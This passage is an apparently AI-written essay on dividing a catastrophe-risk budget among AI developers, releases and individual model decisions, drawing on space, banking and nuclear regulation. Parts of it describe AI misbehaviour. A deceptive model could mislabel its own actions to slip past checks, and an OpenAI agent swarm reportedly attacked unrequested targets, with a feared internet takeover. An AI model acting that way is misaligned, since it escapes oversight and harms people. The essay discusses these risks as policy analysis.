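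Whichever rule the regulator chooses, it should weight the risk of a backup release by the chance that the release will happen. In an example from Stanford Research Institute, a space probe has a five-in-100,000 chance of contaminating a planet and a 50% chance of success. If it fails, planners send a second probe with a one-in-10,000 chance of contamination. The mission's total risk is 5 in 100,000 plus half of 10 in 100,000, or one in 10,000. If an AI developer planned a second model only in case the first disappointed, and the chance of that was 50%, it could count half of the second model's risk, provided it really would cancel the second if the first succeeded.

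### When a sixth developer enters

Stanford Research Institute compared NASA's contamination budget to a pie and asked how planners should provide for "unexpected guests". If a sixth AI developer received the same 0.2% as the other five, the total would rise to 1.2%. For the total to stay within 1%, at least one developer would have to accept less than 0.2%.

If the newcomer arrives before the first release, the regulator can divide the budget by six. Each developer then receives about 0.167%, or 0.042% for each of four releases. Dividing the budget is harder if the newcomer arrives after five years, when the other developers have each made two releases and together used 0.5%. The table assumes that the newcomer wants to make four releases in the remaining five years.

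| Rule | Newcomer's total | Newcomer's share per release | Others' share per remaining release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the newcomer a full extra share (total 1.2%) | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Divide the remaining 0.5% equally among developers | 0.083% | 0.021% | 0.042% |
| Divide the remaining 0.5% equally among releases | 0.143% | 0.036% | 0.036% |
| Set aside one-sixth of the budget at the start | 0.167% | 0.042% | 0.042% |

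Only the reserve lets the five existing developers know their shares from the start. Its drawback is that the newcomer's 0.167% share goes unused if nobody arrives, though the regulator could release part of it each year. Without a reserve, the newcomer's share depends on how much the others have already used. If they had used 0.9% in the first five years, only 0.1% would remain for all six, and the established companies would have shut out a competitor by taking their risks early.

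The regulator can't free up budget by reclaiming the shares of releases that turned out to be harmless. Stanford Research Institute gives the example of a flyby with a six-in-100,000 chance of hitting and contaminating a planet. If NASA reclaimed the share after each miss, it could send 20 such flybys without any of them exceeding its share, but their total risk would be about 1.2 in 1,000, above the ceiling of one in 1,000. The institute compares this to playing Russian roulette repeatedly and treating each survival as proof that the game carried no risk.

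### How five small risks exceed the budget

One of the papers that Sagan and his co-authors responded to in 1967 argued that COSPAR should abandon its sterilisation standards because Soviet spacecraft might already have carried microbes to Mars. AI developers use similar reasoning when they judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by competitors' models.

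*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 published safety policies in October 2025 and found that at least six referred to this comparison, directly or by implication. Anthropic's policy at the time, since rewritten, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards in that situation only if it announced the change, remained more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's test was whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which also implied a comparison with rivals' models.

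Suppose five developers each keep their ten-year risk to 0.1%, for a total of 0.5%. One then weakens its safeguards, raising its own risk to 0.4% and the total to 0.8%, which is still within a 1% budget. The other four respond by relaxing their safeguards until each carries a risk of 0.3%. Each has added only 0.2 percentage points and remains more protective than the first developer, but the total is now 1.6%. OpenAI's condition would prevent this only if 0.2 points counted as a meaningful increase, and Williams and colleagues note that companies have not yet defined "meaningful".

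Developers can reply that acting alone may achieve nothing. The table compares two ways in which the risks from five developers with weak safeguards might combine to give a total of 1.5%.

| Developers with weak safeguards | Total if each adds its own risk | Total if attackers need only one weak model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

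If attackers need only one weak model, each of the five developers has a marginal risk of zero as long as another weak model is available, even though the total risk is 1.5%. A developer that strengthens its safeguards alone pays for the work and may lose customers without making anyone safer. It could increase the risk if those customers moved to a less careful company. If the developers' risks instead add up, one developer can reduce the total to 1.2%, but at least two must act to bring it within the budget.

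This is a reasonable defence for a developer acting alone. It gives a regulator no reason to accept the 1.5%, since a rule that made all five developers strengthen their safeguards would remove the whole risk. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each company can say that he would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

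A regulator can apply the same principle to a risk budget by counting the 1.5% risk once for the group and assigning 0.3% to each of the five developers. If four strengthened their safeguards and one did not, the regulator would assign the full 1.5% to that developer, which would then exceed the budget by itself.

A developer would also struggle to show that the facts justify lowering its safeguards. It would need to know that its rival's model was as capable as its own and less well protected, but companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Even assessing its own model is hard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues add that attackers may not know which model is most useful to them, may find it hard to switch, or may achieve more by combining two models than by using either alone. The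 defence applies even less well to loss of control. In their example, if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing it, a second could double that probability.

Other industries compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to prevent safety from getting worse. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

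### Many releases below the threshold

A developer can also keep each marginal risk small by releasing a model in pieces. Suppose a release needs a share of the budget only if it adds at least 0.05 percentage points of risk. If a new model would add 0.2 points, the developer can avoid needing a share by releasing it as five updates that add 0.04 points each.

*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this "risk creep". It is the "boiling frog" problem described earlier, and it can happen even when nobody is trying to evade the rules, because frequent software updates are normal. If five developers each released one such update every quarter for ten years, the 200 updates could add up to 8%, eight times the budget.

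A fixed baseline is again the remedy:

| Update | Added since the previous version | Added since the baseline | Needs a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 points | 0.04 points | No |
| 2 | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | Yes |
| 3 | 0.04 points | 0.12 points | Yes |
| 4 | 0.04 points | 0.16 points | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04 points | 0.20 points | Yes |

When the second update crosses the threshold, the regulator should count the full 0.08 points against the budget, including the part it had exempted. Otherwise 0.04 points go uncounted, and 25 product lines that each stopped just short of the threshold could together use more than the whole budget. A regulator could avoid this by counting every update, however small, and using the threshold only to decide which ones need a detailed review.

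The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. The first objection supports applying the same baseline to every developer. The second is fair, since the danger from a model that helps with cyberattacks may fall as defences improve. The regulator can allow for this by estimating the risk of both the baseline and the new model under current conditions, but it should not add competitors' recent models to the baseline.

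A rule against slicing shouldn't discourage small steps. Five updates may reveal a flaw sooner than one large release would, and if something goes wrong, the developer can stop after the second, having used only 0.08 points. A fixed number of permitted releases would encourage large releases, since a developer allowed four would have reason to pack as many changes as possible into each. Deducting each release's probability of catastrophe from the budget avoids both problems.

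### Buffers modelled on bank capital

Bank regulators have also dealt with companies that each look safe while the danger to the whole system grows. After the 2008 financial crisis, they agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital when their assets are riskier. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI models that developers use internally. A riskier model would need a larger "buffer" of protection, such as stronger network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more independent audits.

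Mehta would set the buffer using three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems and users, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with half the top level of autonomy and a tenth of the top reach scores 0.05 × C. If the developer connects the model to twice as many systems, the score doubles and the buffer grows.

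Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, if testers are equally independent, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only its public interface. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Few hours or a low score would mean a larger buffer.

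Unlike most developers' policies, the proposal covers the whole industry. A central body would watch for shared weaknesses, such as a way of bypassing safeguards that works on two companies' models. Buffers would grow when capabilities advanced quickly across the industry, and the most important developers would face stricter requirements whatever model they were using.

It would not replace a risk budget, because the total risk could still grow with the number of developers. The scales for autonomy and reach also change as the industry does, which Mehta considers an advantage. If the most autonomous model becomes twice as autonomous, an older model's score halves even though that model is as dangerous as before. This would bring back the moving baseline in a budget, so the regulator would have to fix both scales at the start of the period.

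Bank capital also differs from an AI buffer because it can absorb losses after a bank's investments fail, and a central bank can lend more in an emergency. Mehta acknowledges that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread, and that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could give false assurance.

A risk budget could usefully borrow banking's floor on self-reported risk, even without the rest of the banking system's rules. Banks that used their own models to calculate risk chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. Regulators responded by requiring that a bank's figure for its risk-weighted assets count as at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables as a similar floor for AI. If a regulator's standard method put a release's risk at 0.05% and the developer estimated 0.01%, the same percentage would set the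 charge to the developer's budget at about 0.036%. The developer could still lower its charge by showing that its model was safer than average, but it could not reduce the charge to almost nothing with an optimistic estimate.

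## Dividing a release's share among days and single decisions

A developer whose new model has a 0.05% share of the risk budget still has to decide how much of that share each use of the model may take. In the earlier example, the launch used 0.02% and two years of service used the other 0.03%, or about 0.41 in a million a day. An even split would be best if the work were the same every day, but a model may draft letters in one hour and change the settings of a power station in the next. With equal shares, most of the allowance for the letters would go unused, while the developer might have to turn down valuable work at the power station.

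An even split is easy to check because an inspector can compare every activity with the same number, without estimating each one's benefit. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a paper on steering systems under uncertainty, notes that earlier engineering work also assumed constant shares of risk for simplicity, to make the problem easier to solve.

### One price for every use

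Let bᵢ(rᵢ) be the benefit that use number i brings when it may take a risk of rᵢ. The developer wants to choose the shares that maximise

b₁(r₁) + b₂(r₂) + … + bₙ(rₙ), subject to r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R

where R is the budget for all the uses together. Moving a sliver of risk ε from use i to use j changes the total benefit by about ε × (bⱼ′ − bᵢ′), where b′ is the marginal benefit, the extra benefit per extra unit of risk. As long as two uses have different marginal benefits, the developer can gain by moving risk to the higher one. At the best split, no such gain remains, so every use with a share satisfies

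bᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ

The number λ is the price of risk. A use whose very first unit of risk would bring less than λ gets nothing.

Suppose three uses share a risk budget of 0.14%, and a use given risk r brings a benefit of a√r, with a = 1, 2 and 3 for the three uses. Because of the square root, each extra bit of risk adds less benefit than the one before. The marginal benefit is a/(2√r). Setting it equal to λ gives r = a²/(4λ²), so the shares are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. The table measures r in hundredths of a percentage point.

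| Use | Even share | Benefit | Marginal benefit | Best share | Benefit | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.047% | 2.16 | 0.23 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.5 |
| a = 2 | 0.047% | 4.32 | 0.46 | 0.04% | 4 | 0.5 |
| a = 3 | 0.047% | 6.48 | 0.69 | 0.09% | 9 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.14% | 12.96 | | 0.14% | 14 | |

The best split gives 8% more benefit for the same risk. Alternatively, the developer could keep the benefit at 12.96 and cut the total risk to 0.12%. The gain grows when the uses differ more, and is 46% with a = 1, 1 and 10.

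Once the developer knows how much benefit to require per unit of risk, its staff can judge a new proposal without looking at all the others. At 0.5 units of benefit per hundredth of a percentage point of risk, an action with a risk of one in a million has to bring at least 0.005 units. If the budget were halved, the requirement would rise to 0.71 and some actions that used to pass would fail.

The rule of equalising marginal benefits depends on diminishing returns. If two uses each brought a benefit of r² from a share r of the risk budget, an even split would equalise their marginal benefits but would be the worst choice, because giving the whole budget to either use would double the total benefit. Something similar could happen if a model became useful only with full access to a system.

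Finding the best split also depends on knowing the benefits. If the developer ranks the three uses in the wrong order, and their true values of a are 3, 2 and 1, the split it thought was best brings 10 units, 23% less than an even split. A developer with only a vague idea of what each use is worth should therefore stay fairly close to equal shares.

A developer can find the price by trial and error. At a price of 0.25, total demand from the three uses in the example would be 0.56%, four times the budget. At a price of 1, it would be only 0.035%. Raising the price when demand is above the budget and lowering it when demand is below leads to 0.5. Economists call this process tâtonnement. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) proposes a market-based method of this kind for groups of agents, such as vehicles on a shared mission. Each team in a company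 would need to know only its own benefits and the current price.

Without the adjustment, a penalty for risk does not limit the total risk. Tech Briefs notes that when spacecraft planners subtract an arbitrary penalty for failure from a plan's value, they can't explicitly limit the probability that the mission fails.

### How planning algorithms divide risk

Robotics researchers have turned the same idea into working software. They start from a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a plan breaks some rule. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, use a racing car to explain the two kinds. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of hitting the wall at one instant. A joint chance constraint, the kind a catastrophe risk budget sets, limits the probability of a crash anywhere between start and finish.

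The exact probability of a crash somewhere on the track is hard to calculate, so the algorithm uses the union bound and keeps the sum of the shares for all instants and walls within the limit. Each share then fixes a safety margin. If the car's position errors follow a bell curve, the planned path must stay at least 2.8 standard deviations from the wall for a share of 0.25%, and at least 2.3 for a share of 1%.

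With equal shares, the car keeps the same statistical margin everywhere, even on a straight where it has no reason to go near the wall. A driver would rather save the risk for the corners. Ono and Williams's algorithm moves it there in steps:

1. Give every constraint an equal share of the limit.
2. Find the best plan that respects the resulting safety margins.
3. Check which margins the plan presses against. Stop if it presses against all of them or none.
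4. Wherever the plan keeps well clear of the margin, cut the share part of the way down to the risk that the plan actually runs there.
5. Divide the freed risk equally among the places where the plan does press against its margin.
6. Repeat from step 2 until another round brings almost no improvement.

Suppose a car's plan has a total risk limit of 1%, split evenly over four instants at 0.25% each. The plan reaches its safety margin only at a corner, and its risk at each of the other three instants is 0.05%. Lowering those three shares halfway to the actual risk, to 0.15% each, frees 0.3% for the corner, whose share rises to 0.55%. The margin at the corner shrinks from 2.8 to about 2.5 standard deviations, so the car can take a tighter line.

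Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 randomly generated problems with a 5% limit on the risk of failure. The aim was to keep a moving object between two boundaries with as little control effort (roughly, pushing) as possible. They compared the method with the subgradient method, a standard optimiser for the same risk shares; ellipsoidal relaxation, an older method that uses a very cautious bound; and Particle Control, which simulates many random outcomes.

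| Method | Control effort | Computing time | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 0.33 seconds | 3.8% |
| Subgradient method, shrinking steps | 0.098 | 26 seconds | 1.8% |
| Particle Control | 0.096 | 212 seconds | 2.8% |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.350 | 0.05 seconds | Under 0.001% |

The cautious method needed almost four times as much effort as iterative risk allocation. Particle Control needed about as much effort as iterative risk allocation but took over 600 times as long. Ono and Williams acknowledge that their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best split, but in their tests it was rarely worse than the standard optimiser, and then only slightly. They did not report how much it gained over equal shares. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) found that, for power grids, adjusting the shares reduced excess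 caution more than the other improvement it tested.

The last column of the table shows that much of the gain came from running more risk, up to nearly 4% where 5% was permitted. This is a reason for caution in applying the method to catastrophes. Unused shares under an even split act as an accidental safety margin, which an efficient algorithm removes. A regulator who adopts the efficient rule may also want to lower the ceiling, or require further risk reduction wherever it costs less than the price of risk.

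The algorithm reallocates only risk that the plan will never take. It avoids the mistake in the Mars flyby example, which was to reclaim the share assigned to a danger after that danger had passed harmlessly.

The method requires knowing how errors are distributed, which engineers can measure for a vehicle but nobody can yet measure for an AI model's most dangerous mistakes. Its procedure may still be useful with rough estimates. A developer could start with equal shares and shift risk towards the uses that are reaching their limits, without first valuing every use.

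### How nuclear plants ration temporary risk

A nuclear plant's risk changes from day to day as equipment goes in and out of service. If a plant has two emergency pumps and one is under repair, the other can still do the job, but damage to the reactor core is more likely until the repair is done. The plant's licence traditionally allows a fixed time for the repair, such as seven days, after which the operators must begin to shut the reactor down.

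NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a 2018 template for approving changes to plant licences, describes a more flexible scheme in which operators may calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, from the plant's current condition. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, wrote the method, which an early NEI draft presents as an extension of existing guidance on maintenance risk. The method limits the risk of both core damage and a large early release of radioactive material.

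| What the limit covers | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rate above which operators may not choose to go | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Extra risk in one outage that calls for precautions | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Extra risk used to set the longest repair time | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Extra risk from all extended repairs | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
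| Total risk of the plant | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |

If a configuration adds one in 10,000 a year to the risk of core damage, the extra risk reaches one in a million after 3.65 days, since 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ is a hundredth of a year. If the operators expect the repair to take longer than that, they have to take precautions, such as postponing other risky work. The extra risk would reach one in 100,000 after 36.5 days, but the 30-day limit applies first. A configuration that adds risk five times as fast reaches the same two levels after 17.5 hours and 7.3 days. For a repair with a fixed limit of seven days, the calculation would then give the operators only about seven more hours.

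Although only accumulated risk uses up a budget, capping the risk rate as well gives people time to notice a mistake before it adds much risk. Just under nine hours at one in 100 a year adds one in 100,000, the same as 36.5 days at one in 10,000 a year. But if a repair overruns by a day, the extra day adds 27 in a million at the higher rate and about 0.3 in a million at the lower one.

The limit for each outage does not cap the yearly total, because a plant could have many outages. Ten outages that each used the full allowance would add a risk of one in 10,000. The plant therefore has to review its extended repairs periodically and show that together they add less than one in 100,000 a year, which is about one full allowance.

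Operators must recalculate the repair time before any planned change to the plant and within 12 hours of an unplanned one, unless the change lowers the risk. They can't use the scheme if a system can no longer do its job. If a pump fails unexpectedly, its twin may have the same defect. Until the operators have ruled that out, they must either include the possibility in the calculation or take extra steps to protect the remaining pump.

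These figures come from the 2018 template, and the rules around them have continued to change. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) replaced one of the guides the template relies on. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a July 2026 proposal would let plants use calculated risks to justify more changes without prior approval, with a final version expected around the end of the year or early in 2027. The NRC proposed more changes in September, and the list in gHale (2026), *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, does not include the configuration limits. Anyone relying on the exact numbers should check the current guidance.

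### When an AI safeguard is out of service

AI developers face almost the same situation when a safeguard fails. Suppose a system that monitors a model for dangerous behaviour breaks down, and the risk of catastrophe from running the model rises tenfold, from 0.015% to 0.15% a year. That adds a risk of about 3.7 in a million per day. If the developer allows each outage to add a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, it has 2.7 days to repair the monitoring system or take the model offline.

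The nuclear rules on lost functions and common defects also apply here. If no monitor is working, the model should stop at once, even if the calculation would allow it to continue. If the backup monitor comes from the same base model as the one that failed, the developer should assume the backup may have the same fault until tests show otherwise.

The calculation is much less reliable for AI. A nuclear operator has years of data on how often pumps and valves fail, and the NRC requires peer-reviewed risk models and NRC-approved calculation methods. An AI developer has to guess whether losing a monitor makes the model twice or 100 times as dangerous. At 100 times, the 2.7 days would shrink to about six hours. A developer that can't narrow the range should plan for the shorter time.

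### Why decisions need classes

A widely used model might make a billion decisions in two years. If the developer allowed a total catastrophe risk of 0.02% for those decisions, the average decision could carry a risk of at most one in five trillion. No one can estimate the risk of a single decision that precisely. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was that low would take about 15 trillion comparable decisions without a catastrophe, which is 15,000 times as many as the model would make.

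People also could not review the decisions one by one. At one second each, a billion reviews would take 32 years without a break. An automated checker is fast enough, but its small errors add up. If it treats every risk below one in a billion as zero, it can pass a billion decisions just under that level, with risks that sum to almost 100%. The checker may also share the model's flaws.

Reviewing decisions one at a time also misses danger that is spread across several of them. A model that disables a safety system might do it through 50 small edits, each harmless by itself, so the reviewer has to judge the task as a whole.

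A developer can avoid these problems by setting limits for classes of decisions, defined by what the model can affect. In the following example, the launch charge already covers any hidden flaw common to all the model's work, so the 0.03% for two years of service has to cover only accidents and misuse.

| Class | Decisions in two years | Share | Average risk allowed per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
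| Answers and drafts, with no access to other systems | 1 billion | 0.005% | 1 in 20 trillion |
| Changes to ordinary software and records | 10 million | 0.010% | 1 in 100 billion |
| Instructions to safety-critical equipment | 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 200 million |
| Reserve for exceptional actions | | 0.010% | |

The developer never has to measure the last column directly. It can break the risk of a class into parts that are easier to study. For safety-critical equipment, tests might suggest that one instruction in 10,000 is dangerously wrong and that the engineers who approve instructions miss one bad instruction in 100. If one in 200 of the missed ones would lead to a catastrophe, the risk for the class is

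10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 0.005%

Testers can measure the error rate and the miss rate reasonably well if the tests resemble real use. The final factor still requires judgement, but only one judgement about the class instead of 10,000 about single instructions. The developer can also enforce the limit using quantities it can count. If the number of instructions doubles, the class will exceed its share unless the error rate or the miss rate falls by half.

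A developer can use the price of risk to decide which actions an engineer should approve. Suppose each approval costs $20 and the price of risk is $50 million per hundredth of a percentage point, as in the earlier example of trading between developers. Approving 10,000 equipment instructions costs $200,000 and lowers the risk from that class from 0.5% to 0.005%, a reduction worth about $2.5 billion. Approving all ten million software changes would cost $200 million. Even if the engineers caught 99% of the dangerous ones, the risk would fall by only 0.0099 percentage points, which is worth about $50 million. For software changes, the developer should look for a cheaper safeguard, such as automatic tests or a way to reverse every change.

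At the same price, the average answer in the largest class should carry a charge of 2.5 cents. Charging every answer that amount would do little good, because nearly all the risk probably comes from a few of them. If 1,000 requests about dangerous pathogens accounted for nine-tenths of the class's risk, refusing them would reduce the risk by 0.0045 percentage points and affect one answer in a million. The developer should therefore split off any group whose risk stands out, so that the answers in each class are about equally dangerous.

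Software outside the model should decide which class an action belongs to, based on the permissions the action needs. If the model classified its own actions, a flawed or deceptive model could label an instruction to a power station as an ordinary change to a record.

### Exceptional actions

Some actions won't fit any class, either because they are new or because they would bypass a normal safeguard. These are few enough for people to assess one at a time, and they draw on the reserve. With a reserve of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, the developer could borrow the nuclear practice of requiring more care at a tenth of the limit:

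| Estimated risk of the action | Part of the reserve | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 in a million | Up to 1% | The safety engineer on duty |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1% to 10% | A senior safety officer, with extra precautions |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Over 10% | The regulator |

A power company, for example, might normally require engineers to approve a model's instructions to the grid, but ask to let the model act alone during a storm because approval takes too long. If assessors think this adds one in 1,000 a year to the risk of catastrophe, the first 3.65 days would use one in 100,000, a tenth of the reserve. The senior officer could approve up to 3.65 days, and only the regulator could extend that. The rate of risk should also be capped, as at a nuclear plant, so that nobody can justify an extremely dangerous hour because it is short.

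Related actions have to count as one, as with releases split into small updates. Otherwise the company could ask for four separate one-day periods without any request going to the regulator. Unrelated actions need a running total, since 100 approvals, each carrying a one-in-a-million risk, would use up the whole reserve without anyone above the engineer on duty reviewing them.

Someone other than the person who wants the action should assess its risk, and the upper end of the estimated range should determine who approves it. If the risk of letting the model run the grid for a day could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000, the request should go to the regulator, even if the most likely figure is one in 300,000.

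## Taking the risk early or late

A 1% chance of catastrophe does about as much expected harm now as it would nine years from now, provided that people can otherwise expect a long future. Suppose the future would otherwise last 1,000 years and every year counts equally. Taking the risk now loses ten years on average, and taking it nine years from now loses 9.91. If the future would last only ten years, the average losses are 0.1 and 0.01 years, so waiting avoids nine-tenths of the loss.

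With 1,000 years ahead, the front-loaded plan from the first example (0.55% in the first year and 0.05% in each of the other nine) loses 9.98 years in expectation. The back-loaded version loses 9.93, a difference of about 16 days. Anyone arguing seriously for taking the risk early or late therefore has to identify something that changes over the decade. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds for drug trials leave most of the allowed error for late in the trial, but they don't justify taking catastrophe risk late, because they limit false conclusions rather than injuries.

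Waiting can make the same act safer, because researchers improve their methods, testers find flaws, and the developer can still change its mind. Keeping that option matters most when the act is irreversible. Suppose assessors think that publishing a model's weights carries a risk of either zero or 0.8%, with even odds, so publishing now carries a 0.4% risk. If a year of study would settle the question, the developer can wait, publish only in the safe case, and run no risk from publication. Waiting would forgo a year of benefits if the weights turn out to be safe.

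But during a delay, the background risk from pandemics or nuclear war continues, and the benefits of the new technology arrive later. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most of them. Early systems may also be weaker, so people could recover if the systems failed.

### Deployment risk against background risk

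Suppose that deploying a system today carries a 0.4% risk of catastrophe, that the risk halves with each year of safety research, and that background risk is 0.1% a year until a successful deployment ends it.

| Deploy | Deployment risk | Background risk while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| After 1 year | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| After 2 years | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
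| After 3 years | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.35% |
| After 5 years | 0.0125% | 0.5% | 0.51% |

Total risk is lowest, at 0.29%, after about a year and a half. Until then, each extra month of research removes more risk than it adds. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers and finds that taking risks of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity.

Background risk doesn't count against a ceiling on AI risk, so a regulator who looked only at the ceiling would always tell the developer to wait longer.

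The result also depends on deployment ending the background risk. If deployment removed only half of that risk, waiting would add half as much risk, and the best delay would be about two and a half years. If it removed none, people would face a 1% background risk over the decade whatever the developer did. The safest date would then be the end of the period, when the deployment risk would have fallen to 0.0004%. Anyone who argues for early deployment on safety grounds therefore has to explain which dangers the new system would remove, and how soon.

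### When safety comes from experience

Researchers may not be able to make a system much safer until they have worked with it. The next table changes only how the deployment risk falls over time. In the last row, a limited pilot adds a 0.02% risk of its own but lets the deployment risk halve every year again.

| How safety improves | Total now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
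| Halves yearly through research alone | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.35% |
| Falls 10% a year through research alone | 0.4% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 0.59% |
| Improves only after deployment | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Halves yearly if a pilot runs meanwhile | 0.4% without a pilot | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.37% |

Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the deployment risk falls by at least a quarter in that year. If research alone is too slow to achieve this, deploying immediately is better than waiting, and running the pilot first is better than either.

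Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) uses this reasoning to explain why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 but wants a slowdown now. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument for building a system before spending a long time on its safety, but a weaker one for releasing it, because researchers can get much of the insight by studying the model inside the company.

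Small failures can also reveal a danger while people can still contain it. Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacks hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

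Suppose a flaw has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe when it appears in a weak model and a one-in-ten chance in a strong one. If there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists, finding it early carries a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, and finding it late carries a 0.1% risk. The developer should accept the early risk if it will act on what it learns and no safer test would reveal the same thing. If its later plans would not change, the early exposure only adds to the total risk.

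The same argument can't justify a large irreversible step. If the developer publishes the weights to find out whether they are dangerous, it learns the answer too late to act on it. It is sensible to start with risks that are small, informative and easy to stop, and to leave the irreversible ones until there is little more to learn.

### How long Bostrom's patient should wait

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery gives the strongest case for moving fairly soon. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. An immediate launch raises their life expectancy if

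(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97%.

The more useful question is how long to wait for the surgery to become safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the launch risk falls. If that risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g). Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best date shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

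p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom points out that very slow progress favours an early launch because people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the work is soon done.

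The model overstates the harm of short waits because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people with 40 years left won't die in the next five. The relevant rate is even lower for someone who counts only extinction as a loss. The following table uses the same formula with a launch risk that starts at 20%. Its last row assumes that a successful launch ends a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

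| Loss from waiting | Wait if launch risk falls 10% a year | Wait if it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.8% of people die each year | 11 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 29 years | 7.1 years |

(The 11 years would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.)

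Most of the disagreement about timing is about which row is right. Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. In online discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, and he notes in his preface to the forum version that the paper leaves out other important factors. He also cites his 2003 argument that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

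These objections don't undermine a practical lesson of Bostrom's fuller model about when to pause. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Progress would be very rapid for the first weeks or months, somewhat slower over the following year, and slower still after that. A pause at that stage would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

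He also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that depends on test results. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk of catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, so repeated failures keep it from launching. Such tests can't replace a risk budget, though, because a regulator would need a great many of them to distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 4% risk. The first system would pass 99.6% of the time and the second 96%.

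### Discounting

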